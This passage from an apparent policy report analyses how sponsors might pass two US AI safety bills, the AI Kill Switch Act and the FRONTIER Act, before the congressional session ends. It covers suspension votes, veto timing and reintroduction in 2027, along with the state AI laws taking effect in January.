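When the press reported Lieu's plans on 8 December, the Congress had less than four weeks left. The ordinary route, through hearings, a markup and separate votes in each chamber, would be very hard to complete in that time. Two shortcuts gave the sponsors a better chance.

House leaders could bring a bill to the floor under a procedure called suspension of the rules, even if no committee had approved it. The procedure limits debate to 40 minutes and bars floor amendments, but passage requires two-thirds of the members voting. In the Senate, quick passage would require the consent of every senator. A single objection would send the bill back to the slow process, with its 60-vote threshold.

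Alternatively, the sponsors could attach their text to a large bill that Congress felt obliged to pass, such as one on defense or government spending. The AI Kill Switch Act would be easier to attach because it is 15 pages long and involves only one House committee. The FRONTIER Act involves two committees and has broken cross-references and an unsettled clause on state law. Republican leaders in both chambers would have to agree to include either bill.

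Trump's opposition would then be the last obstacle. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so neither party could do it alone. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or return a bill. If Congress adjourns before then, he can block the bill by not signing it, and Congress cannot override him. Even if Congress sat until its last day, any bill that reached Trump after 22 December would face that risk. Attaching the text to a defense or spending bill would also help, because he would lose more by vetoing the whole package.

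### Starting again in 2027

If neither bill passes, the sponsors can reintroduce them in the new Congress. Each would get a new number and committee referral, and cosponsors would have to sign on again. Votes from the old Congress don't carry over, but that would matter little here because neither bill is known to have received one.

Democrats would then chair the committees. Trahan would be in the majority and Obernolte and Moran in the minority, so a Democrat would probably lead each bill. Lieu expected Democratic control to bring more AI hearings and votes. He told the December audience that going unregulated was no longer an option for the industry.

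Lieu and Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, had also proposed a select committee on AI with subpoena power. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, was reportedly open to the idea, but LaCasse noted that Democrats on committees that already oversee AI might resist it. The select committee could compel companies to explain incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, but unless the House also gave it authority over legislation, the bills would still go to the existing committees. A bill that merged the FRONTIER Act with the AI Kill Switch Act would probably go to at least three of them.

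Reintroduction would let the sponsors correct the FRONTIER Act's drafting errors, define loss of control and decide whether Commerce or DHS could stop a model in an emergency. They could make those changes before filing, without needing a committee to adopt amendments. Lieu's testing and auditing bill would also have to start again if he introduced it in December, so introducing it then would mainly open negotiations for 2027.

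The sponsors would still need Republican votes under a Democratic majority. Trump could still veto a bill, but they would have two years instead of a few weeks to win his signature or find the votes to override him.

The state laws would also be harder to displace by then. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, two days before the new Congress begins. The FRONTIER Act's original clause would then remove duties that companies were already meeting in three states, whereas in July only California's law was in force.
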